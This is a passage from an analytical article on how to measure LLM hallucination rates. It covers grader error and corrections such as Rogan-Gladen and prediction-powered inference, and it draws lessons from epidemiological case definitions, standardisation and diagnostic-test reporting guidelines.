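|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Max-pooling Network Revisited* | 95% | 99.5% | 91.5% | 47% | 52% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | 88% | 97% | 85% | 28% | 38% |
| *Beyond Final Answers* | 79% | 92% | 49% | 68% | 79% |

All three graders reported more errors than people did. The legal grader often marked answers wrong that human raters accepted, where the answer was consistent with the facts but not specific enough. The grader that checked agent records flagged 36 of roughly 71 sound records.

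Other graders are too lenient. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.44 for correctness, while the human raters averaged 1.24. Their averages for groundedness, or support from the retrieved text, were almost the same (1.67 and 1.63), but kappa was only 0.40. The grader and the raters often disagreed about individual answers, and these differences cancelled out in the averages.

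*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) shows more clearly how grading errors can cancel out. Monperrus, a software researcher, asked 29 models for his own biography and listed the false statements. Five models then acted as graders, searching the biographies for statements on the list. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each found 87.5% of the false statements, but 99% of the statements Gemini 3 Pro flagged were false, compared with 65% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 would therefore count about 35% too many false statements, and Gemini 3 Pro about 11% too few. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash found only 57%, but its total would be just 7% too low because its false alarms nearly made up for the statements it missed. All five had an easier task than most graders because they were given the list of errors, but they could not detect any others.

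Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Peer review is a different task, but a panel of models like the one in FACTS Grounding may also overlook the same errors.

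### A production check that missed most defects

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An analyst read transcripts of test conversations and recorded problems that recurred. The system's automatic check had caught 2 of 9 such problems in one batch (22%) and none of 23 confirmed defects in another batch of 100 conversations. Pooled across batches, it caught about 18%. The defects included hallucinations, such as invented statistics and phantom items in the customer's cart, as well as other errors, such as placing an order without a clear confirmation.

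The 18% understates how well the language model inside this check did. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described faults in the cart or the confirmation step. But its scoring form had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It scored 113 of the 114 faults under brand voice. Neither the scores nor any of the 125 notes affected the pass-or-fail result, because the check failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

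The 18% therefore measures the whole automatic check. The language model's own sensitivity is unknown, because nobody compared its notes with human labels conversation by conversation. The figure is also rough, since 2 out of 9 has a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 55%, and the simulated conversations included extra cases of the kind the check handles worst, mostly faults that span several turns. A grader can spot a reply in the wrong language from that reply alone, but to tell whether "confirm my order" led to the right order, it has to go back to what the assistant proposed three turns earlier.

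### From the apparent rate to the true rate

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them contain a hallucination, a true rate of 5%. The table shows what two graders would report.

| | Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.98 | Sensitivity 0.60, specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
| Sound outputs flagged, out of 950 | 19 | 95 |
| Apparent rate | 6.4% | 12.5% |

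The second grader misses four times as many hallucinations as the first but reports about twice the rate. In general,

*apparent rate* = *sensitivity* × *true rate* + (1 − *specificity*) × (1 − *true rate*).

The first term is the hallucinations the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. When hallucinations are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the hallucinations caught, because nearly all outputs are sound. At a true rate of 5%, a one-point change in specificity moves the apparent rate 19 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. If GPT-5-mini graded a model that was wrong 5% of the time, with the error rates it had on TruthfulQA, the apparent rate would be 13%, though its labels would still match human labels on 92% of the answers.

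Grader errors matter most for the models with the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Argon the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 4%. If the grader mistook 2% of Argon's abstentions and partly correct answers for wrong ones, the true rate would be about 2%.

A grader with the same sensitivity and specificity for every model also makes models look more alike than they are. It multiplies the gap between their rates by *sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1, known as Youden's J. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, J is 0.5, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 5.

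Solving the equation for the true rate gives

*true rate* = (*apparent rate* + *specificity* − 1) / (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1).

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same correction can estimate the true hallucination rate from an automated grader's results. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.70 flags 10% of outputs. If its specificity is 0.95, the estimated true rate is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%. If its specificity is 0.98, the estimate is 0.08/0.68, or 11.8%. A three-point difference in specificity therefore determines whether the flagged rate is too high or too low.

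The estimate is negative whenever the apparent rate is lower than the expected rate of false alarms. A grader with a specificity of 0.95 should flag 5% of outputs even if all of them are sound. If it flags only 3%, the estimated true rate is below zero. This can happen by chance, or because the outputs used to measure specificity were harder to grade than those in the test.

No correction can recover the true rate from a check that flags nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' second batch, the analyst had confirmed 23 defects but the apparent rate was zero, so the formula gives zero or less whatever the sensitivity. When a check with low sensitivity does flag something, the correction is large but very uncertain. With a sensitivity of 0.20, an apparent rate of 10% becomes 50% if the specificity is perfect and 33% if it is 0.95.

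### Estimating the grader's errors

Testers rarely know a grader's sensitivity and specificity in advance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the grader have labelled. The grader's results on the hallucinated outputs give its sensitivity, and its results on the sound ones give its specificity. (The two terms are swapped in their paper because they measure accuracy.) The tester then puts both estimates and the apparent rate from the full test into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

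The confidence interval has to reflect uncertainty in all three figures. Let *a* be the apparent rate on *n* outputs, *h* the corrected rate, *Se* the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ hallucinated outputs, and *Sp* the specificity measured on *m*₀ sound ones. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *h*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *h*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

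The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly to improve it for small samples, and cut it off at 0 and 100%. They simulated 10,000 tests, each with 1,000 outputs and 200 calibration labels. Their interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, but an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values.

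Suppose the grader in the earlier example flagged 10% of 5,000 outputs, and the calibration set had 100 hallucinated and 100 sound outputs. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is 7.7%, plus or minus 6.3 percentage points. About 93% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so running the grader on more outputs would hardly narrow the margin.

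Dividing the labels better between hallucinated and sound outputs reduces the margin somewhat. Lee and colleagues first label about ten outputs of each kind, then use the results to decide how many more of each to label. Their rule would give roughly 43 hallucinated and 157 sound outputs here, which cuts the margin to 5.3 points. But a tester can't choose hallucinated outputs before someone has identified them, and picking outputs that the grader flagged would make its sensitivity look too high.

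Correcting for a grader's errors can take more labels than Lee and colleagues' main example suggests. They report that about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide for a grader with error rates of 30% and 10%. But the corrected accuracy in that example is zero, so the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. If the same grader passed 50% of outputs instead of 30%, the same number of labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

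When few human labels are available, it may be better to ignore the grader and report the share of a random sample that people flag. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with their correction method. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. Many published hallucination rates are below that range. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven graders they tried was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

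### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is another way to combine the two kinds of label. The tester subtracts the human rate on the calibration set from the grader's rate on the same set, then subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the full test. If the grader flags 11% of the calibration set and people flag 8%, the difference is 3 points, so an apparent rate of 10% on the full test becomes 7%. The tester doesn't need to estimate the grader's sensitivity or specificity.

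A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate on the calibration set and adjusts it using the grader's results. The better the grader's labels predict the human ones, the larger the adjustment. If the grader's labels don't predict the human ones at all, the result is close to the human rate alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also derived the most precise estimator possible without further assumptions, and showed that it is equivalent to PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. For the example above, with 200 calibration outputs drawn at random from the 5,000, their formulas give these margins around the true rate of 7.7%.

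| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.7 |
| PPI | 3.7 |
| PPI++ | 3.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.4 |

The 4,800 outputs that only the grader checked help surprisingly little here. They don't narrow the margin of error under PPI, and they narrow it by less than a percentage point under PPI++.

PPI can go wrong when the calibration set doesn't resemble the test set. Suppose a tester reuses an old calibration set in which half of the outputs are hallucinated. The same grader would flag 37.5% of that set, 12.5 points fewer than people did. PPI would add those 12.5 points to the apparent 10% and report 22.5%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 7.7%, because it uses the grader's separate error rates for hallucinated and non-hallucinated outputs, which don't depend on how common hallucinations are. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula mainly for this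 reason. But a team that can label a random sample of the outputs it is testing has little reason to give up the precision of PPI++.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make better use of a small number of human labels. They estimate the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This stops a few unusual labels from producing an absurd correction. If the ranges are wrong, the estimate will be biased, a risk they accept in return for less random variation. Their method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. A version that treats outputs separately according to the grader's confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels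 were scarce.

### When the grader's accuracy depends on the model

The Rogan-Gladen formula lets a tester calibrate a grader once and reuse the result for every model, but only if the grader is equally accurate on all of them. GPT-5-mini typically raised false alarms on hedged or incomplete answers, so it would probably raise more false alarms for a model that hedges often.

Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 5%. The grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.98 for the first model and 0.95 for the second. The apparent rates are 6.4% and 9.3%. If the tester corrects both using the first model's calibration, the results are 5.0% and 8.2%. The correction widens the false gap between the models from 2.9 points to 3.2.

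In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found much larger distortions in real data. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Subject | True lead | Uncorrected | Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | PPI++, separate calibration |
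|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a 33-point deficit with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than flagging answers at random. PPI++ got the direction right but made the lead three times too large.

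Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a shared correction. That check would have caught the problem in biology, but probably not the one in mathematics, where J was 0.40 and 0.52 and the difference could have been due to chance. The shared correction still made a near tie in mathematics look like a clear win for Qwen. Checking J also requires human labels for each model, which removes much of the saving that shared calibration was meant to provide.

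All of these methods assume that human labels are correct, so any errors in the labels carry over into the results. If a perfect grader flags all 100 hallucinations among 1,000 outputs, but people notice only 60 of them, the other 40 count as false alarms and the grader's measured specificity is 900/940, or 95.7%. The Rogan-Gladen formula then lowers the true rate of 10% to 6%, the rate the people reported.

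Human annotators miss real errors. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 conversations independently. They disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one annotator had missed a genuine defect. Atasoy and colleagues re-judged disputed summaries and concluded that 73% of those from SummEval and 83% of those from QAGS-C contained a hallucination. The measured accuracy of both grading models rose under the new labels. The adjudicators had seen the models' reasons, which may have influenced them, but a grader's apparent false alarms should still be rechecked before they all count against it.

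### Artificial Analysis's change of grader

On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Luna had replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the grader for AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash earlier in the year. The company chose Luna for its "strong agreement with human judgment", but on its methodology page the company mentions validation only on two other tests, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents, and gives no sensitivity or specificity.

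The announcement reports the change's effect only on the company's overall Intelligence Index and gives no hallucination rates from before and after it. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. These figures also reflect new graders for the other two tests and a new version of a fourth, so they don't show the effect on AA-Omniscience alone.

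A large change in a model's hallucination rate could have little effect on its Index score. At the time, accuracy on AA-Omniscience had a weight of 8% in the Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate had a weight of 4%. A 10-point rise in a model's hallucination rate would therefore have lowered its Index score by only 0.4 points.

Claude Fable 5 is an example of how this could happen. Its published hallucination rate rose by almost nine points between June and September. Under the August weights, that rise would lower the Index by about 0.34 points, but the model's accuracy also rose over the same months, which would raise the Index by about 0.33 points, so the total would hardly change.

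Fable 5's hallucination rate rose mostly because the denominator shrank. Partly correct answers and abstentions together fell from about 17% of all questions to 13%, which would have raised the rate from 55% to about 61.5% even if the share of wrong answers had stayed the same. This would be expected if Luna accepted as correct some answers that Gemini had marked as partly correct or not attempted, in which case more generous grading would have raised the measured hallucination rate.

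Fable 5's figures don't prove that the grader was responsible. The model could have given different answers in a new run, or Artificial Analysis could have changed how it handled questions blocked by Anthropic's safety filter. It doesn't say whether it ran the models again in August or had Luna grade their stored answers. Its version history uses the word "regraded" for two other updates but not for this one.

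The scores published since October can't settle this either, because version 1.1 also changed the questions. Artificial Analysis could settle it by having both graders mark the same stored answers and publishing how many moved from each category to each of the others. Without that comparison, a difference between rates from before and after August 6 may come from the grader, even when the model and questions are the same.

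## How epidemiology defines and counts a case

Epidemiologists' counts of disease cases can also jump when the amount of disease in a population has hardly changed. They guard against this mainly by writing down what qualifies as a case before anyone starts counting. *Lesson 1* of a training course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calls this a case definition, a set of standard criteria for classifying whether a person has a particular disease or condition.

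### What a case definition contains

Most case definitions combine clinical criteria, such as symptoms, with laboratory results. Definitions for outbreaks often add limits on time, place and exposure. In March 2026, for example, health officials in Canterbury, England, investigated an outbreak of meningococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis. *Large outbreak of group B invasive meningococcal disease in young adults* gives their four-part definition of a confirmed case.

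- Clinical: a diagnosis of meningitis, septicaemia or another invasive disease.
- Laboratory: at least one of four findings, such as the bacterium's DNA in a part of the body that is normally sterile.
- Time: an infection that began on or after 1 March 2026.
- Exposure: a link to the outbreak through a particular nightclub, a university or close contact with another case.

Someone who caught the same disease in February was not a case in this outbreak. Definitions for routine national surveillance usually leave out such limits, because they are meant for comparing different years and places.

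A fixed definition will miss some patients. Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness with fever and rash, has no distinctive laboratory test, so its US definition requires at least five days of fever and four of five physical signs, such as swollen lymph nodes in the neck. A child with only three signs doesn't count, even if a doctor is confident of the diagnosis and treats it. CDC's 1997 *Case Definitions for Infectious Conditions Under Public Health Surveillance* states that its definitions are for reporting cases, and that a doctor may use other evidence to diagnose a patient who doesn't meet them.

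Epidemiologists accept these misses because flexible judgement makes counts impossible to compare. Before 1990, the United States had no uniform definitions for reporting, and state health departments often applied different criteria to similar cases, so a difference between two states' counts could come from the disease or from the criteria. If every state uses the same definition and it misses a similar share of patients in each, the comparison is still fair.

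People checking for hallucinations face the same choice. A lawyer checking one answer should use any evidence available, but a tester comparing two models needs a rule that treats both alike, even if the rule misses some errors.

How broad a case definition should be depends on its purpose. CDC's definition of a suspected case of rubella is "any generalized rash illness of acute onset", which also covers measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. Officials use broad definitions when missing a case would be dangerous. Someone tracing the source of a *Salmonella* outbreak would rather count only patients with a positive laboratory test, because including people with diarrhoea from another cause would obscure the pattern.

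### Tiers of certainty

Epidemiologists often use several tiers of case definition instead of choosing between a broad definition and a strict one. Under the 1996 US definition of measles, anyone with a fever and a rash is a suspected case. A probable case has a rash lasting at least three days, a temperature of at least 38.3°C, and a cough, runny nose or conjunctivitis, but has no informative laboratory result and no known link to a confirmed case. A confirmed case has either a positive laboratory result or the full set of symptoms plus a link to a confirmed case. When a laboratory result arrives, officials reclassify the case as confirmed or remove it from the count.

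The tier names do not mean the same thing everywhere. *Sociodemographic inequalities in the epidemiology and vaccine uptake within a large outbreak* describes a measles outbreak in Birmingham, England, in 2023 and 2024, in which a confirmed case required a laboratory result. An untested patient with typical symptoms and a link to a confirmed case would have counted as confirmed under the US definition but only as probable in Birmingham. Readers therefore need to see the criteria when comparing two counts of confirmed cases.

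The Brighton Collaboration, an international group founded in 2001, writes tiered definitions for illnesses that may follow vaccination. *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings* (Sintayehu, Shaum and colleagues, 2024) explains the five levels these definitions use. Level 1 is the most certain, and levels 2 and 3 accept weaker evidence to capture more true cases. Level 4 means there is too little information to classify the event, and level 5 means it is not a case. Separating the last two matters because a missing test result isn't evidence that the patient is well.

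*Neonatal seizures*, one of the group's definitions, sets out the procedure. The user first checks whether an event meets the lowest level of certainty, then moves up as far as the evidence allows and records that level. Another definition, *Neonatal death*, stresses that the levels grade certainty, not severity. Even a death can be level 2 or 3 if nobody can confirm the details.

Sintayehu and colleagues applied these definitions to 203 events at Ethiopia's largest referral hospital. They placed 187 in levels 1 to 3 and nine in level 5, leaving only seven unclassified. But the level an event reaches also depends on the tests a hospital can run. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, level 1 requires a spinal fluid test. Only one of the 11 patients had been given that test, and none of the cases reached level 1. For myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, 17% of the hospital's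 cases reached level 1, compared with 35% in an Australian study and 39% to 42% in Sweden. Swedish doctors had better access to heart scans and biopsies, so the higher percentage there doesn't mean that their patients were more likely to have myocarditis.

### What happens when the definition changes

In January 1993, CDC expanded its definition of AIDS for adults and adolescents. It added three illnesses and included anyone infected with HIV whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, was below 200 per microlitre of blood. CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* states that health departments reported 103,500 cases in 1993, up 111% from 49,016 in 1992. Of the 1993 cases, 55,432 qualified only through the added conditions. The other 48,068 met the old definition, 2% fewer than in 1992.

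The increase varied by state and sex. The added conditions accounted for 35% of North Carolina's cases and 71% of Colorado's, so the change also altered how the two states compared. Reported cases rose by 151% among women and 105% among men.

Much of the rise was a backlog. More than half of the patients reported in 1993 had been diagnosed in an earlier year, and CDC expected reports to fall in 1994. Reports were 178% higher in the first quarter of 1993 than in the same quarter of 1992, but the difference was 67% by the fourth quarter, so an estimate of the trend based on the first quarter alone would have been much too high.

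CDC also warns that the old-definition count isn't exactly what it would have reported without the change. Once a clinic had reported a patient on the basis of a cell count, it might not report a later illness that would have met the old criteria. But following up these patients could also have revealed illnesses that clinics would otherwise not have reported. The 2% fall is therefore approximate.

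A faster jump came during the first weeks of COVID-19. China's health authorities issued the fifth edition of their diagnostic criteria on 4 February 2020, and Hubei province, where the outbreak began, started using it on 12 February, according to *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19*. The new edition let doctors in Hubei, but nowhere else, count patients whose scans showed pneumonia even if they had no positive test for the virus. The aim was earlier diagnosis and treatment, according to China Services Info's *Feb 13 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China*, which puts Hubei's total at 48,206 cases by the end of 12 February.

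Hubei had added 14,840 cases overnight, raising its total by 44%, and 13,332 of them had only a clinical diagnosis. The World Health Organization (WHO) continued to count only laboratory-confirmed cases. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 12 February lists 2,022 new cases in the whole of China, and the next day's report lists 1,820. New cases had therefore either risen by a record number or fallen slightly, depending on the definition used. WHO said it had left out the clinical cases "for consistency", and asked China when those patients had fallen ill. A day later, WHO listed the two kinds of case in separate columns, with 36,602 laboratory-confirmed and 15,384 clinically diagnosed cases in Hubei.

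Separate columns show the effect of one change, but China had issued seven editions of its COVID-19 case definition by early March 2020. The first required a link to Wuhan, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia and a full genome sequence of the virus. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated how much each revision increased the share of infections counted as confirmed cases.

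| Change of edition | Estimated increase in the share detected | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| First to second | 7.1 times | 4.8–10.9 |
| Second to fourth | 2.8 times | 1.9–4.2 |
| Fourth to fifth | 4.2 times | 2.6–7.3 |

Multiplied together, these estimates imply that the share of infections detected was more than 80 times as large under the fifth edition as under the first. Tsang and colleagues calculated that China would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by 20 February if it had used the fifth edition from the start and had enough tests, compared with the 55,508 it reported. Ignoring the revisions would also have made the epidemic seem to grow faster than it did, because part of each day's rise came from the wider definition.

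Tsang and colleagues estimated these figures with a model, not a recount. They assumed that infections grew exponentially until the lockdowns of late January and that each revision had the same effect in every region. China was also expanding its laboratories during these weeks, so some of the increase they attribute to the definitions may come from more testing. The range for the total, 161,000 to 359,000, doesn't cover the possibility that these assumptions are wrong.

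### A tiered definition of a hallucination

The same approach can handle an answer with several kinds of fault. Suppose a user gives a chatbot a web page about the discovery of penicillin and asks for a summary with one article for further reading. The answer contains ten checkable items, of which seven are true and on the page. The other three are a wrong date for Alexander Fleming's discovery (1926, where the page correctly has 1928), a true remark that isn't on the page (that Fleming shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain), and an invented article with a journal, volume and page numbers.

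A tester's definition could cover every checkable claim and reference in the answers that one named version of a model gives to a fixed list of prompts, with stated settings and between two stated dates. These limits correspond to person, place and time in an epidemiological case definition. The tester would count each false statement and each reference to a work that doesn't exist, and would name in advance the encyclopaedia and library catalogues they will use to settle doubtful items.

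- Suspected: the supplied page doesn't support the item, and nobody has checked further.
- Probable: the page contradicts the item, or a search of the named sources finds no support for it.
- Confirmed: a named outside source contradicts the claim. For a reference, no named catalogue lists the work and the cited pages contain something else.
- Unclassifiable: the grader tried to check the item but could not open the source needed.
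- Not a case: the named sources support the item. If it is missing from the supplied page, the tester records it separately as a true addition.

As with measles, an item can change tier as evidence arrives.

| Item | Grader has only the page | After a search of the named sources | After opening the cited journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Probable | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| True remark | Suspected | Not a case (true addition) | Not a case (true addition) |
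| Invented article | Suspected | Probable | Confirmed |
| Confirmed, out of ten items | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| All three tiers, out of ten items | 30% | 20% | 20% |

With more checking, the strict rate rises and the broad rate falls until both reach 20%. A tester whose grader sees only the page can't confirm anything under this definition, just as the Ethiopian hospital could rarely reach level 1 because it lacked tests. If that tester published only the confirmed rate, 0%, the model would look perfect. If the tester publishes all the tiers, readers can see that the 0% comes from a lack of checking, and can compare the results with another tester's at a tier that both graders could reach.

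The tiers don't measure harm, so severity needs its own column. After the first search, the wrong date ranks higher than the invented article, even though the date may matter little to the user and the article could waste an afternoon in a library.

A tester who counts faithfulness errors instead would define the event as any statement the page doesn't support. The date and the remark about the Nobel Prize would then both be confirmed cases at the first look. The article would need a separate rule, because the user asked for something the page doesn't contain. Both definitions are reasonable, but their rates shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

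People and automated graders would still have to apply the wording in the same way. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), which helps set the US definitions, has a notation that lets software apply them. CSTE's *How to Read Sufficient/Necessary/One or More Notation* defines S as a criterion that is enough on its own, N as criteria that must all be present, and O as a group from which at least one must be present. In the confirmed tier above, contradiction by a named outside source would be an S. The two tests for a reference would both be N, because a real article may be missing from catalogues, or the model may have given the wrong page numbers for it.

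### Direct standardisation

Even with one definition, two hallucination rates can differ because the tests contained different proportions of easy and hard questions. Epidemiologists face the same problem when one town has more deaths than another because it has many more old people, though it may be just as healthy. They remove this effect by direct standardisation, which means calculating a death rate for each age group in each town, then averaging these rates using the same weights for both towns.

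Suppose model A answers 2% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones wrongly, while model B answers 4% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrongly. One tester gives A a set with 20% easy questions, and another gives B a set with 80% easy questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on easy questions | 2% | 4% |
| Error rate on hard questions | 30% | 40% |
| Share of easy questions in its test | 20% | 80% |
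| Published rate | 24.4% | 11.2% |
| Rate on a half-and-half mix | 16% | 22% |

A's published rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30% = 24.4%, and B's is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40% = 11.2%. B seems more than twice as reliable, although it is worse on both kinds of question. With the same equal mix of the two kinds of question, A's rate is 16% and B's is 22%, which correctly ranks A as more reliable.

Because A is better on both kinds of question, it would lead on any mix, as long as both models were given the same one. But a third model with error rates of 1% on easy questions and 45% on hard ones would do worse than A on the half-and-half mix, at 23%, and slightly better if more than about 94% of the questions were easy. The ranking then depends on the weights, so a tester should publish the rate for each group to let readers apply their own. For example, someone whose customers ask mostly about famous people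 would want to give more weight to the better-known pages in Bang and colleagues' Wikipedia test.

Standardising can also make a rate less precise. If B's test had 1,000 questions, only 200 were hard, and the half-and-half mix raises their share of the overall rate's weighting from a fifth to half. The 95% margin of error then grows from about 1.7 percentage points around the published 11.2% to about 3.5 points around the standardised 22%.

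The groups have to be the same in both tests, and the tester has to define them without looking at the results. If "hard" means the questions that a model got wrong, its error rate on hard questions is 100% by definition. Standardisation does not correct grader errors. Where there are enough labels, the tester should apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to each group's rate before averaging, because a grader may raise more false alarms on hard questions than on easy ones.

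Before any of this, the denominator has to be labelled correctly, and even the CDC course mislabels one. It compares birth rates of 13.8 in Delaware and 11.4 in Pennsylvania "per 1,000 women aged 15–44 years". Dividing the births it lists by these rates gives about 0.8 million and 12.3 million people, which is roughly each state's total population.

### The proposal for an "AI epidemiology"

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025; published in *AI & Society* in 2026) proposes applying this way of working to AI systems used by professionals such as doctors and lenders. Its starting point is that epidemiologists have often identified a danger before anyone understood its mechanism. John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water without knowing about the bacterium, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer decades before biologists worked out how smoke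 causes it. Similarly, an institution might learn where its AI tools tend to go wrong without understanding what happens inside them.

To do so, it would reduce every exchange to eight fields. The first three summarise what the professional asked, what the AI recommended and the reasons it gave. For the next three, a language model grades the possible harm, the fit with the institution's policy and the support from evidence, each as high, medium or low. The last two record whether the professional overrode the recommendation and what they chose instead. A bank could then find, for example, that the reasons for rejecting one type of mortgage applicant are regularly weak.

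Such patterns mean little unless the judge's scores are consistent, which Tempest-Walters illustrates with blood lipids. According to the paper, early cholesterol tests were so inaccurate and varied so much between laboratories that nobody could validly compare populations. CDC's standardisation programme established a common reference method for more than 500 laboratories, and manufacturers with poor reagents had to improve them before certification. In this account, researchers could establish reliable links between cholesterol and heart disease only after this standardisation.

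The evidence for the proposal so far is a small demonstration. Tempest-Walters had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 57 treatment plans twice. The plans covered 19 invented rheumatology cases, with one plan per case from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. The two runs gave the same score for evidence 81% of the time (kappa 0.74) and for policy 84% of the time (kappa 0.79). For possible harm they agreed 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16 because nearly all the scores were in the top category.

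Agreement between two runs shows that the judge is consistent, but both runs could be wrong. On support from evidence, the judge gave GPT-4's plans a higher average score than the specialists' plans (2.11 against 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 3). Tempest-Walters attributes this to the judge's instructions, which limited it to the official treatment guideline, while the specialists often relied on other evidence. The judge can therefore mark a true claim as unsupported, just as a grader who has only the penicillin page would mark a true claim about the Nobel Prize as unsupported.

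Tempest-Walters acknowledges a more basic difference from epidemiology, which is that the measuring instrument is a language model, like the system it measures. Biases that the two share could make outputs look better than they are. For example, a judge trained on similar text may have learned the same false claim and mark it as correct. The paper's safeguards, which include a judge from a different model family and reference documents, reduce the problem without removing it. Another difference is that the lipid programme had an accurate reference method for correcting each laboratory's results. The nearest equivalent for hallucinations is careful human labelling, and people disagree about many of the difficult cases.

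### Where the analogy fails

A set of test prompts exists only because a tester wrote or collected it, so it is not a population like the residents of a city, who exist whether or not anyone studies them and can be counted in a census. Few testers can draw a random sample of what users ask. OpenAI can do so for ChatGPT, but the result wouldn't apply to a law firm using the same model. People also change what they ask as they learn what a model does well, so the mix of questions shifts with the model.

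This also limits direct standardisation. Epidemiologists can take their weights from a census, but there is no equivalent for prompts. Testers can still agree on a mix of prompts and compare models on it fairly, as long as they present the result as a comparison and not as an estimate of everyday risk.

The second difference is that a model changes with each version. Measles is much the same disease as it was ten years ago, so a long series of counts describes the same disease throughout. Developers replace models within months and sometimes update an online service without changing its name, and the new version may be better on one kind of question and worse on another. A hallucination rate therefore applies only to the version tested, and a series of rates for "ChatGPT" describes several different systems.

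Tempest-Walters deals with part of this by stamping each record with the version of the policy, evidence and categories in force at the time. When a category splits in two, each new category lists the original as its parent, so analysts can add the two together and continue the old series. A record of hallucinations would also need the versions of the model and the grader.

Testers who keep a model's outputs have one advantage over epidemiologists, because they can regrade those outputs under another definition and see how the count changes. CDC couldn't find out exactly how clinics would have reported AIDS in 1993 under the old definition.

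## A reporting protocol modelled on diagnostic-test guidelines

Testers can regrade old outputs only if they kept the outputs and recorded how they produced and graded them. Medicine had a similar problem with diagnostic tests, because published studies often left out how the researchers chose patients or confirmed which ones were ill. In 2003, a group of researchers and journal editors published the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD), a checklist of what every such study should report. Much of the checklist also applies to reports of hallucination rates.

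### What STARD requires

In a diagnostic accuracy study, patients receive both the test under evaluation (the index test) and the reference standard, the best available way of finding out whether they have the disease. The researchers then calculate the index test's sensitivity and specificity. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015) explains that these two figures vary with how patients present, which tests they have already had and how the researchers define the reference standard. A reader who doesn't know these details can't tell whether the figures would hold in another hospital.

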